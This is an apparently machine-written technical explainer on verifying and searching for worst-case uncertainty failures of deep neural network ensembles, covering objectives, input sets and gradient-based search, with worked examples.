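# Finding and bounding the worst-case uncertainty failures of neural network ensembles

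## Deep ensembles, their uncertainty estimates and what a verifier does

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately on the same task and combined into one predictor by averaging their outputs. Averaging usually makes the predictions more accurate, and the spread of the outputs gives an estimate of uncertainty. Users take a prediction as well founded when the members give similar answers, and they take a wide spread as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. For example, a hospital might let software sort the scans on which the members agree and send the rest to a radiologist.

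The safety of that arrangement depends on how reliable the spread is on the worst input it meets. One can search for that input, which produces concrete examples of failure, or try to prove that no failure within some set of inputs exceeds a given size. Such proofs belong to neural network verification, which treats a trained network as a mathematical function and proves statements about its outputs.

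### How an ensemble produces an uncertainty estimate

Most of the relevant work concerns classifiers. The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for K classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive, sum to one, and depend only on the differences between logits. The ensemble's probability for each class is the plain average of its members' probabilities.

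The use of such ensembles to estimate uncertainty, and not just to improve accuracy, goes back to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. In their recipe, every member has the same architecture and trains on the whole training set; only the random starting weights and the order of the examples differ. Giving each member its own random resample of the data, as is common with other kinds of ensemble, made results worse, since such a resample holds only about 63% of the distinct examples. Each member trains on a proper score, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The usual choice is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. They recommended five members. On ImageNet, a large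 photograph benchmark, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the NLL from 0.959 to 0.809, while going from five to ten cut them only to 18.7% and 0.789. The recipe has barely changed since, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still describes one architecture, one dataset and several random seeds.

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training set about equally well, and separately trained members end up at different ones. The members should agree where the data determine the answer, and elsewhere each extrapolates in its own way. The spread of their predictions is therefore an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data themselves. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares aleatoric uncertainty to doctors who all feel too unsure to make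 a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty to doctors who make contradictory ones. In a two-class problem both groups can average out to fifty-fifty, so separating them requires the members' individual predictions.

There is decent evidence that reading the members' spread as uncertainty often works. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then fed them letters. As they added members, the averaged probabilities on the letters became markedly less confident. But among the letters, the members agreed most on "I", which looks like the digit 1. The method doesn't compare new inputs with the training data, as Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* for networks that stand in for engineering simulations. If the members converge to highly correlated solutions, their spread is narrow even where their shared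 prediction is wrong.

Gillis and Trappenberg's survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates in deep learning. It notes, however, that five members take five times as much computation as one, and that the lead over rival methods shrinks once each member is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that for networks operating on graphs, disagreement among members collapsed to nearly zero, and the modest gains from ensembling came almost entirely from better predictions.

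### Three ways the estimate can fail

**The members agree confidently on a wrong answer.** This is the most dangerous failure, because any safeguard based on disagreement accepts the input. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, built an ensemble of ten digit classifiers, each trained to resist small changes to a different digit. Among 1,000 test images, they found one, labelled 6, that all ten networks classified as a 1.

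**The members disagree on an input that should be easy.** The same ten networks disagreed on 97 of the 1,000 images, so a system that required unanimity would have rejected those 97. Averaging the networks' outputs gave an error rate of 1.5%, which implies that the average was right on roughly 80 of them. A false alarm does less harm than a confident mistake, but someone still has to deal with it. An adversary who can trigger false alarms at will can also make a safeguard useless.

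**The stated probabilities score badly.** In this failure, the ensemble puts too little probability on the true class, whether or not its members agree. A confident unanimous error always scores badly. An input on which four members are confidently wrong and one is right also scores badly, but the spread among the members gives some warning. On any input, the NLL of the averaged probabilities is at most the average of the members' NLLs, with equality only when all members put the same probability on the true class. This guarantee doesn't limit how large either quantity can be.

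Good results on test data do not rule out any of the three on a particular input, partly because test metrics are averages. Suppose an ensemble has an average NLL of 0.10 over 10,000 test images. A hundred of those images could have an NLL of 5, meaning the true class got less than 1% probability, and still account for only half of that average. Calibration is also an average, so errors can cancel out. Heiss and colleagues point out that calibrated networks are often overconfident far from the training data and underconfident close to it, and that these two errors cancel over the validation set.

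The other part is that a test set contains very few of the inputs a system might receive. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can change by at most two brightness levels, the image has $5^{784}$ variants, about $10^{548}$, ignoring the limits at black and white. Nearly all of them look the same to a person, and a test set normally contains only one.

### What a verifier decides

Verification needs a precise description of the network and of the permitted inputs. The networks in this literature are mostly ReLU networks, which alternate layers of weighted sums with the function ReLU(v) = max(0, v). This function passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Exact reasoning is possible because the logits are a linear function of the network's input once we fix which ReLUs pass their input on and which return zero. The softmax is not linear in any region, which makes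 questions about probabilities harder to verify than questions about classes. The permitted inputs usually form a distance ball, which contains all points within distance ε of a given input. Under the most common distance, no pixel may change by more than ε.

*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic query as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier determines whether some input satisfies both. It answers either SAT (satisfiable), with a concrete input that does, or UNSAT, which amounts to a proof that no such input exists. The output condition normally describes the bad behaviour, so UNSAT is the desired answer. Some texts state the wanted property instead. For example, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the function f(x) = x and the claim that the output is at least 1 whenever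 x is within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample.

A toy ensemble illustrates both answers. It has two members, A and B, which take a single number x as input and choose between two classes. Both give class 1 a logit of 1. For class 2, A computes a logit of 2·ReLU(x) and B computes 2·ReLU(−x). At x = 0, both have the logits (1, 0) and pick class 1. We let x range over all points within distance 1 of 0 and suppose that class 1 is correct for all of them.

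| Condition on the outputs | Answer |
|---|---|
| A picks class 2 | SAT, for example x = 0.8 |
| B picks class 2 | SAT, for example x = −0.8 |
| A and B pick different classes | SAT, for example x = 0.8 |
| A and B both pick class 2 | UNSAT |

The last row follows from two cases. If x is zero or more, ReLU(−x) is zero, so B has the logits (1, 0) and picks class 1. If x is zero or less, the same holds for A. At least one member is therefore always right, so the members cannot agree on a wrong class anywhere in this ball, although they can disagree. Exact solvers work in much the same way, splitting into cases over the ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. A real network may have thousands of these.

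For badly scored probabilities, the useful question is how high the ensemble's NLL can go inside the ball. At x = 0, the averaged probability of class 1 is 0.731 and the NLL is 0.313. A search that tries x = 0.8 finds a probability of 0.543 and an NLL of 0.611. This NLL is an attack value, the worst value found at a concrete input, so the true maximum must be at least as large. A certified bound is a value proved to be at least as large as the true maximum. We can get a crude one by treating the members separately. Each member's probability of class 1 can fall to 0.269 but no lower, so the average is at least 0.269 and the NLL is at most 1.313.

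The true maximum is 0.693, at either end of the ball. The certified bound is valid but almost twice the true maximum, because it combines A's worst case, at x = 1, with B's, at x = −1, and no single input produces both. From the attack value and the bound alone, we would know only that the maximum lies between 0.611 and 1.313. A better search or a better proof could narrow that gap, but we can't tell from its width whether the search or the proof is lacking.

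*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. The separate treatment of A and B is sound but incomplete. It cannot prove that the NLL stays below 1, although it does, so it should return "unknown", which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists as a possible output alongside "holds" and "violated". A complete verifier would prove the bound, given enough time. A search alone cannot, because if it finds no input with an NLL above 1, either no such input exists or the search missed it.

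The same bracketing works on real ensembles. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an ensemble of five digit classifiers with an average NLL of 0.105 over the first 100 test images. They proved that if every pixel of each image may change by up to two of 256 brightness levels, the average worst-case NLL is at most 0.251. At four levels, their best bound was 0.690. The unaltered images belong to the permitted set, so 0.105 is a weak lower bound, and the average worst-case NLL for two levels lies between 0.105 and 0.251. These two figures don't show whether such small changes can really more than double the ensemble's NLL or the upper bound is loose. Wei and colleagues also ran a gradient-based attack to raise the lower bound.

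### From single networks to ensembles

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, with networks ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. Jonas and Evans extended single-network methods to ensembles in 2020 and knew of no earlier work that had certified an ensemble defence. Their guarantees cover the class that the ensemble picks but not its probabilities. In 2022, Amir and colleagues added queries that check whether two members can err on the same input. Wei and colleagues extended verification to uncertainty scores in 2023 and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied the verification of deep ensembles. Given the two earlier papers, that claim is too strong for ensembles in general, but it seems fair for proper scores such as the NLL. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks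 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's yearly contest, in which the organisers run every tool on the same hardware and use standard file formats for the networks and the properties to prove.

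## Stating the failure as an optimisation problem

A solver needs two things before it can do anything useful with an ensemble: a number that grows as the uncertainty estimate gets worse, and a set of inputs over which to maximise it. Written out, the problem is

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; J\bigl(f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)\bigr)$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_M$ are the members, $J$ is the objective and $\mathcal{X}$ is the input set. Every member receives the same $x$. That may sound too obvious to state, but the loose bound on the toy ensemble of A and B came from ignoring it.

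Verifiers for single networks solve a special case. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the most widely studied property is local robustness, which requires the classifier to assign the correct class to every input in a ball of radius ε around a given sample. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025), which applies verification methods to electricity grid planning, gives the usual numerical form, in which the verifier minimises a weighted sum of the network's outputs over the ball and compares the minimum with a threshold. If the weights are 1 for the logit of the correct class, −1 for that of a rival class and 0 for the rest, a positive minimum proves that the correct class has a higher logit than the rival throughout the ball. An ensemble allows many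 more choices of $J$, and different choices can have different worst-case inputs.

### Eight objectives

Let $z^{(m)}_k$ be member $m$'s logit for class $k$, $p^{(m)}_k$ its probability, and $\bar p_k$ the average of $p^{(m)}_k$ over members. The correct class is $y$, and $n_k$ is the number of members whose top class is $k$. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ is largest when all classes are equally probable.

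| Measure | Formula | Failure it can expose | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $z^{(i)}_k - z^{(j)}_k$ | Two members far apart on one class | Linear in the logits |
| Pairwise distance | $\sum_{i<j} \sum_k \lvert z^{(i)}_k - z^{(j)}_k \rvert$, or the same with probabilities | Disagreement anywhere in the ensemble | Convex and piecewise linear |
| Vote split | $M - \max_k n_k$ | Members picking different classes | Neither convex nor concave; constant in steps |
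| Variance | $\frac{1}{M} \sum_m \sum_k (p^{(m)}_k - \bar p_k)^2$ | Disagreement, with large gaps weighing most | Convex, quadratic |
| Entropy of the mean | $H(\bar p)$ | Doubt of any kind; if low on a wrong class, a confident error | Concave |
| Mutual information | $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_m H(p^{(m)})$ | Disagreement, without the doubt that members share | Convex in the members' probabilities |
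| NLL | $-\ln \bar p_y$ | Too little probability on the true class | Convex; linear once we drop the logarithm |
| Brier score | $(1 - \bar p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} \bar p_k^2$ | The same, and worse if one wrong class takes the rest | Convex, quadratic |

Calibration error is missing because it belongs to a whole set of predictions and not to one input.

The last column describes each measure as a function of the members' outputs. None of the measures is convex in the input $x$ in general, because the networks aren't, but the properties in the column still affect the choice of solver. For ReLU networks, a measure that is piecewise linear in the logits is also piecewise linear in $x$, so an exact solver can maximise it directly. Measures that use probabilities also involve the softmax, which such a solver can handle only through bounds.

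For curved measures, it also matters whether the search minimises or maximises. Over a convex set, any local maximum of a concave function is also the global maximum. A convex function has its maximum on the boundary of the set, where it may have several local maxima. On the interval from −1 to 2, $x^2$ has a local maximum at −1 and a higher one at 2. Distance, variance and mutual information are convex, so they are easier to minimise than to maximise, while the entropy of the mean is concave and easier to maximise.

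An ensemble can fail by giving too little uncertainty or too much. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes over-confidence attacks, which try to lower the uncertainty, and under-confidence attacks, which try to raise it. Neither requires the correct label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) defines a Minimum Variance Attack, which directly minimises the variance of the predictions.

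### What each measure leaves out

Raw logits are a poor basis for comparing members because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Members with logits (1, 0) and (101, 100) give identical probabilities, although their raw logits are 100 apart. For two classes $a$ and $b$, a safer comparison is the difference between the margins of members $i$ and $j$, $(z^{(i)}_a - z^{(i)}_b) - (z^{(j)}_a - z^{(j)}_b)$, which is still linear in the logits.

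The variance equals the sum of squared distances between all pairs of members, divided by $M^2$. For two members with a single output, maximising the variance is therefore the same as maximising the absolute difference between their outputs, which removes the quadratic term from the objective. Regression also has no softmax, and Gillis and Trappenberg give the variance of the members' predicted means as the epistemic part of the total variance there.

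Vote counts are easy for a solver to handle but unusable for a gradient method. The condition that member $i$ picks class $a$ is a short list of linear inequalities on the logits. With five members and ten classes, a solver needs at most 360 queries to settle whether the vote can split, because it compares each of the other four members with the first for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different classes. But the vote count changes only at the boundaries between classes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It also ignores confidence, so a split between members at 51% counts the same as one between members at 99%.

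The entropy of the mean prediction combines the members' shared doubt with their disagreement, and mutual information removes the shared doubt. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) describes mutual information as the well-known way to quantify epistemic uncertainty in a deep ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that it stays low when members give diffuse but different answers. For example, two members with probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) pick different classes, but their mutual information is only 0.020, compared with 0.637 for (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). The maximum for two members is ln 2, or 0.693.

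One alternative in Gillis and Trappenberg's survey averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, over all pairs of members. This average has no upper limit, and a single improbable class can dominate it. Suppose two members give (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.10, 10⁻¹²). Their probabilities differ by at most 0.01 for any class, yet their average pairwise KL divergence is 0.058, higher than the 0.041 for the members at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Such cases may be rare enough to ignore on a test set, but a maximiser will find them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each member with the average of the pair and has an upper limit. It ranks the two examples sensibly, giving 0.0018 for the first and 0.010 for the second.

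Wang and colleagues use a simpler summary, the interval from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives a class. The width of the widest interval is the largest of $K M (M-1)$ linear functions of the probabilities (200 for five members and ten classes). One could maximise these one at a time. Wang and colleagues also object more fundamentally to maximising disagreement, because disagreement between members that differ only in their random starting weights mainly shows how sensitive training is to chance. A certified bound on disagreement has the same weakness.

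Scores avoid it, since they compare the ensemble with the truth, but they need a label. For the NLL, Wei and colleagues use the fact that the logarithm preserves order: the input with the highest NLL is the input with the lowest $\bar p_y$, so they minimise that probability, a linear function of the members' probabilities. The Brier score takes more work because it is convex, and Wei and colleagues want to maximise it. They replace each square by a straight line that lies above it. If a probability $p$ must lie between $l$ and $u$, then

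$$p^2 \le (l + u)\,p - l\,u$$

with equality at both ends. The line overshoots by at most $(u-l)^2/4$, which is 0.04 for the interval from 0.2 to 0.6. The result is a valid upper bound on the Brier score that a convex solver can maximise.

With two classes the Brier score is $2(1 - \bar p_y)^2$, so it has the same worst input as the NLL. With more classes the two scores can rank inputs differently. An ensemble that gives the true class 0.30 and a single wrong class 0.70 has an NLL of 1.20 and a Brier score of 0.98. If it instead gives the true class 0.28 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong classes, the NLL rises to 1.27 while the Brier score falls to 0.58. The Brier score therefore ranks the more confident error as worse, which is the better order here for someone worried about confident errors. It also cannot exceed 2, whereas the NLL is unbounded.

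### A running example

Two members with one input and one output are enough to show how much the choice matters:

$$f_1(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.4), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Both outputs are zero up to $x = -0.4$. Between −0.4 and 0, only $f_2$ rises, reaching 0.4. Above 0, $f_1$ rises twice as fast as $f_2$, equals it at $x = 0.4$ and exceeds it by 0.6 at $x = 1$. This is the largest difference between the outputs.

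If each output is now the logit of class 1, with the logit of class 2 fixed at zero, the probability of class 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-f})$. At $x = 1$ the members give 0.881 and 0.802, a difference of 0.079. At $x = 0$ they give 0.500 and 0.599, a difference of 0.099, which is the largest in the interval. The sigmoid is steepest at a logit of zero and flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so the logit gap of 0.4 at $x = 0$ produces a larger difference in probability than the gap of 0.6 at $x = 1$.

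| Measure | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | Worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.400 | 0.600 | x = 1 |
| Probability difference | 0.099 | 0.079 | x = 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.0049 | 0.0058 | x = 1 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.688 | 0.437 | any x up to −0.4 (0.693) |
| NLL, if class 2 is correct | 0.797 | 1.842 | x = 1 |
| Brier score, if class 2 is correct | 0.604 | 1.416 | x = 1 |

Mutual information moves the worst input back to $x = 1$, because it weights the same gap in probability more heavily near certainty. At $x = 1$ the members put 12% and 20% on class 2, which is a bigger relative disagreement than 50% and 40%. The entropy of the mean peaks where both members give every class equal probability. Neither member ever gives class 2 the higher probability, but from just above $x = -0.4$ up to $x = 0$, $f_1$ is exactly tied while $f_2$ favours class 1. Whether the vote splits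 there depends on the tie-breaking rule, so the specification has to include one.

The right measure depends on how the uncertainty estimate is used. If software refers a scan to a radiologist whenever mutual information exceeds some threshold, then mutual information needs a bound, and a proof about logits helps only to the extent that it can be converted into one. Here, the curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a logit difference of at most 0.6 implies a probability difference of at most 0.15. This conversion is crude, since the true maximum is 0.099.

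### Absolute differences take two problems

Disagreement has no sign, so the natural objective for two members is $\lvert f_1(x) - f_2(x) \rvert$. A solver that maximises linear functions cannot take it directly. The trick for minimising an absolute value is to introduce a number $t$, require $t \ge d$ and $t \ge -d$, and make $t$ as small as possible. For maximising, $t$ would have to satisfy $t \le d$ *or* $t \le -d$, and that "or" is not a linear constraint. The simple way out is to solve both cases:

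$$\max_x \lvert f_1 - f_2 \rvert = \max\Bigl\{ \max_x\,(f_1 - f_2),\; \max_x\,(f_2 - f_1) \Bigr\}$$

In the running example, the two maxima are 0.6, at $x = 1$, and 0.4, at $x = 0$. Solving only for $f_1 - f_2$ happens to give the right answer here. If $x$ could go no higher than 0.5, solving only for $f_1 - f_2$ would give 0.1 and miss the true maximum of 0.4.

The number of problems to solve depends on how one combines the differences across several outputs. For the largest absolute difference over $K$ classes, $2K$ problems suffice. For the sum of the absolute differences, every combination of signs could matter, which gives $2^K$ problems, or 1,024 for ten classes. In practice one would give the solver a binary variable for each sign, and fix it wherever simple bounds show that the difference cannot change sign.

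Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, build their method on this objective. They train several networks on the same task and compute, for each pair, the largest difference between the outputs over a domain of inputs. Their networks for arithmetic and internet congestion control have a single numerical output, so they use the absolute difference. For two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley, they compare only inputs where both outputs satisfy a condition, such as neither being positive. They compute the maximum difference under each of two such conditions and keep the smaller of the two maxima.

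### Confident agreement on a wrong label

Constraints on the outputs are also what it takes to state the most dangerous failure. Minimising disagreement alone is useless, since the minimum usually lies at some ordinary input on which all members are right. The problem has to demand a wrong answer first. Choose a wrong class $w$, a measure of disagreement $D$ and a margin $\tau$, and solve

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} D(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z^{(m)}_w(x) - z^{(m)}_k(x) \ge \tau \;\text{ for every member } m \text{ and every } k \neq w$$

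With ten classes, $w$ has nine possible values, and each gives a separate problem. Because this is a minimisation, any input found that satisfies the constraints now gives an upper bound on the minimum disagreement for a wrong consensus, and a proof gives a lower bound. The best outcome is that no input satisfies the constraints.

Amir and colleagues used a weaker condition in their 2022 work on choosing ensemble members. Two members have a mutual error if both misclassify the same input. One may predict 3 and the other 8, so their disagreement still gives a warning. Requiring every member to predict the same $w$ excludes such cases.

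The constraints are linear in the logits, but people usually state confidence as a probability. A margin of $\tau$ over every rival guarantees

$$p_w \ge \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\tau}}$$

With ten classes, a margin of ln 81, about 4.39, guarantees that a member gives $w$ at least 90%. Conversely, a member that gives $w$ at least 90% leaves at most 10% for any other class, so its margin is at least ln 9, about 2.20. If an input meets the constraints at 4.39, every member is at least 90% confident in the wrong class on that input. If no input in the set meets them at 2.20, the set contains no such case. If some input meets them at 2.20 but none does at 4.39, deciding whether the set contains such a case requires the softmax.

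In the running example, suppose class 2 is correct and we require both members to give class 1 a logit of at least 0.5. Then $x$ must be between 0.25 and 1. At $x = 0.4$ both logits are 0.8, so the members agree perfectly on the wrong class, with 69% confidence. If we require 80% confidence instead, $x$ must be at least 0.986 and the smallest possible difference between the logits rises to 0.586, so a more confident consensus is harder to reach here. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* reports something similar for an earlier attack on real networks, which needed particularly large perturbations because it had to change the prediction as well as reduce the uncertainty.

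Another way to express the same worry is to maximise the NLL over the inputs that a system accepts, which are those with $D(x) \le \delta$. This may be closer to how people use ensembles. Suppose again that class 2 is correct and the system accepts probability differences of up to 0.08. The worst accepted input is $x = 1$, with an NLL of 1.84. A stricter threshold of 0.05 excludes everything above $x = 0.685$ and lowers the worst NLL to 1.48. For the convex measures, $D(x) \le \delta$ is a convex constraint on the outputs, so it adds little difficulty.

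### Writing down the input set

Let $x^0$ be the given input, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Four limits on the change to $x^0$ are common. The last column of the table gives the range over which the value of a first-layer unit with weights (3, −4) can vary when ε is 0.1.

| Limit | Constraints | What the solver needs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞: no input changes by more than ε | $x^0_i - \varepsilon \le x_i \le x^0_i + \varepsilon$ | Simple bounds (a box) | ±0.7 |
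| l2: Euclidean distance at most ε | $\sum_i (x_i - x^0_i)^2 \le \varepsilon^2$ | A quadratic cone | ±0.5 |
| l1: the changes sum to at most ε | $-a_i \le x_i - x^0_i \le a_i$, $\;\sum_i a_i \le \varepsilon$ | Linear constraints and auxiliary variables $a_i$ | ±0.4 |
| l0: at most $s$ inputs change | $(1-b_i)x^0_i \le x_i \le (1-b_i)x^0_i + b_i$, $\;\sum_i b_i \le s$ | Binary variables $b_i$ | Depends on the pixel limits |

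The auxiliary variables in the l1 encoding may exceed the actual changes. This is harmless because if their sum is within the budget, so is the sum of the absolute changes. Without the auxiliary variables, the l1 ball would need $2^n$ inequalities for $n$ inputs. In the l0 encoding, $b_i = 0$ fixes the pixel at its original value and $b_i = 1$ lets it change freely. The set is not convex. There are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels out of 784, and the solver chooses among them by setting the binary variables.

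If a solver can't handle the quadratic constraint, one could replace the l2 ball with the box around it. Any bound proved on the box also holds on the ball, but the box is much larger. With 784 pixels, its corners lie 28ε from the centre.

The valid range $0 \le x_i \le 1$ applies in addition to each of the four limits. For l∞, intersecting this range with the box can shrink the box considerably. A black pixel can only get brighter, so its interval has half the usual width, and most pixels in an image of a white digit on a black background are black. Real images also have whole-numbered brightness levels. The continuous set contains every allowed image with such levels, so a certified bound remains valid, although the solver may return a worst-case input with brightness values between those levels.

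Preprocessing makes it easy to apply a limit at the wrong scale. If a network divides its pixels by a standard deviation of 0.25, a limit of 0.01 on changes to the raw image becomes 0.04 on changes to the network's input. If ensemble members use different preprocessing, the best approach is to constrain the raw image, which they share, and treat the preprocessing as an extra linear layer at the start of each member.

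### How far a first-layer unit can move

A first-layer unit computes $v = w \cdot x + b$ before its ReLU. Moving the input from $x^0$ to $x^0 + d$ changes $v$ by $w \cdot d$, so the ranges in the table follow from how large $w \cdot d$ can get within the budget.

Under l∞, every input can move by ε in whichever direction helps, so the maximum is $\varepsilon \sum_i \lvert w_i \rvert$. For weights (3, −4) the best change is (0.1, −0.1), which gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Under l1 the whole budget should go to the largest weight. The change (0, −0.1) gives 0.4. Under l2 the best change points along the weights themselves, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and (0.06, −0.08) gives 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. The general rule is

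$$w \cdot x^0 + b - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_q \;\le\; v \;\le\; w \cdot x^0 + b + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

where $p$ is the norm that limits the change and $q$ is its dual norm. The dual of l∞ is l1, the dual of l1 is l∞, and l2 is its own dual.

These ranges determine how many ReLUs are unstable, meaning that their input can be negative or positive within the input set. An exact solver must split each unstable ReLU into cases. Suppose the unit above has the value 0.6 at $x^0$. Under l∞ it can range from −0.1 to 1.3, so it is unstable. Under l2 it stays between 0.1 and 1.1, so its ReLU passes the value on unchanged.

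Pixel limits tighten the ranges further. With $x^0 = (0, 0.5)$ the first pixel cannot decrease, so the l∞ range shrinks from ±0.7 to between −0.4 and +0.7. Under l1, the extreme values come from changing the pixel with the largest weight until it reaches black or white, then using any remaining allowance on the pixel with the next largest. Under l0, only the pixel limits restrict how far a chosen pixel can move. If one pixel of $(0.5, 0.5)$ may change freely, the unit's value can change by up to 2 in either direction.

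The rule is exact for only one first-layer unit at a time, because two units usually cannot reach their extremes on the same input. Deeper layers need other methods. The rule also shows why radii under different norms are not comparable. For a unit with 784 weights of equal size $a$, the same $\varepsilon$ can move the unit's value by up to $784a\varepsilon$ under l∞, $28a\varepsilon$ under l2 and $a\varepsilon$ under l1.

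### Local balls or the whole domain

The advantage of a ball around a labelled image is that the label applies throughout the ball, provided ε is small enough that no permitted change alters what the image shows. The NLL, the Brier score and the wrong-label constraints then have a definite meaning at every point in the ball. This condition fails at large radii. At an l∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, which has no correct label. Wei and colleagues used much smaller radii, of at most 0.016.

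But a hundred balls of that size contain almost none of the images a camera might produce, and the inputs that people most want an ensemble to flag are unlike any labelled example. In 2024, Amir and colleagues therefore used boxes that cover a whole operating domain. In their pole-balancing task, training used cart positions from −2.4 to 2.4, and the box extended this range to −10 to 10 while keeping the training bounds for the other three inputs. Their arithmetic networks trained on numbers from −10 to 10, and the box ran from −1,000 to 1,000 in each of ten inputs. The system's designer sets such bounds from knowledge of the domain or from simulations. The result covers every input in the box, so it holds for any probability distribution over the box.

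There is normally no formula for the correct answer over a whole domain, so disagreement is the only objective left. The boxes in that work also have at most 30 inputs. The corresponding box for small greyscale images has 784 pixels, each ranging from 0 to 1, and almost all the images in it are noise, so a large disagreement somewhere in it would not be surprising. The disagreement would also be harder to bound, because wide input ranges make far more ReLUs unstable.

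### Keeping the inputs plausible

Adding constraints that describe real inputs gives a search region between a tiny ball and a box full of noise. Many of these constraints are linear and add little work for an exact solver. For example, a minimum reading cannot exceed the average reading, the shares of a mixture add up to one, and neighbouring pixels seldom change in opposite directions. Suppose the two inputs of the unit with weights (3, −4) are neighbouring pixels whose changes may differ by at most 0.02. With ε = 0.1 under l∞, the unit's range falls from ±0.7 to ±0.16. If only the overall brightness may vary, so that both pixels change by the same amount, the range falls to ±0.1.

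When measurements are correlated, an ellipsoid usually describes the inputs better than a ball. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) covers ellipsoids and flat-sided regions using semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices. For an ellipsoid with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and radius $r$, the l2 argument still applies and gives a range of $\pm r\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. With equal variances of 1, a correlation of 0.9 and $r = 0.1$, the same unit moves by at most 0.18, compared with 0.5 without the correlation. The paper also relaxes the hard boundary by fixing the mean and covariance of the inputs and limiting the tail risk under the worst distribution with that mean and covariance.

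Linear constraints and ellipsoids can't describe fog, a different scanner or a new style of handwriting. For such changes, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts a generative model inside the specification. The permitted inputs are $x = G(u)$, where $G$ is a network trained to reproduce a real-world shift and $u$ ranges over a small set of settings. If $G$ is itself a ReLU network, the combined system remains piecewise linear and the same solvers apply, though they have more units to handle. The guarantee is only as good as $G$, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges, and does not cover heavy fog if $G$ cannot produce it.

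Adding a constraint can only lower the true maximum. A proof can therefore safely leave out a plausibility constraint, because a bound over the larger set of inputs also holds for the smaller one, though it may be loose. Leaving the constraint out of a search isn't safe, because the worst input found may be one that the constraint would have excluded. Adding a constraint that real inputs violate is a more serious mistake, because it makes the bound look better than it should and can't be detected from the solver's output.

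## Searching for bad inputs with gradients

The search method that takes the least computation is to start at a point in the input set and repeatedly change it in the direction that increases the objective. Backpropagation, which computes gradients with respect to the weights during training, can also compute them with respect to the input while the weights stay fixed. Most papers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD), whether they minimise or maximise. It works on networks far larger than an exact solver can handle, but it yields only attack values, not a certified bound.

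### One run, step by step

The given input is again $x^0$, and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the points that the search visits.

1. Choose a starting point $x_1$ in the input set, usually $x^0$ plus a small random change.
2. Run $x_t$ through all $M$ members, compute the objective $J$, and store the point if its value is the best so far.
3. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to the input. By the chain rule it is a weighted sum over members, with one backward pass for each:

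$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Bigl(\frac{\partial f_m}{\partial x}\Bigr)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial f_m}$$

4. Take a step of size α. Under l∞ the usual step is $x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x J)$, which moves every input by α in its uphill direction. Under l2 it is $x_t + \alpha \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2$.
5. If the new point lies outside the input set, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
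6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, often a hundred times or more, then restart from another point and keep the best result of all runs.

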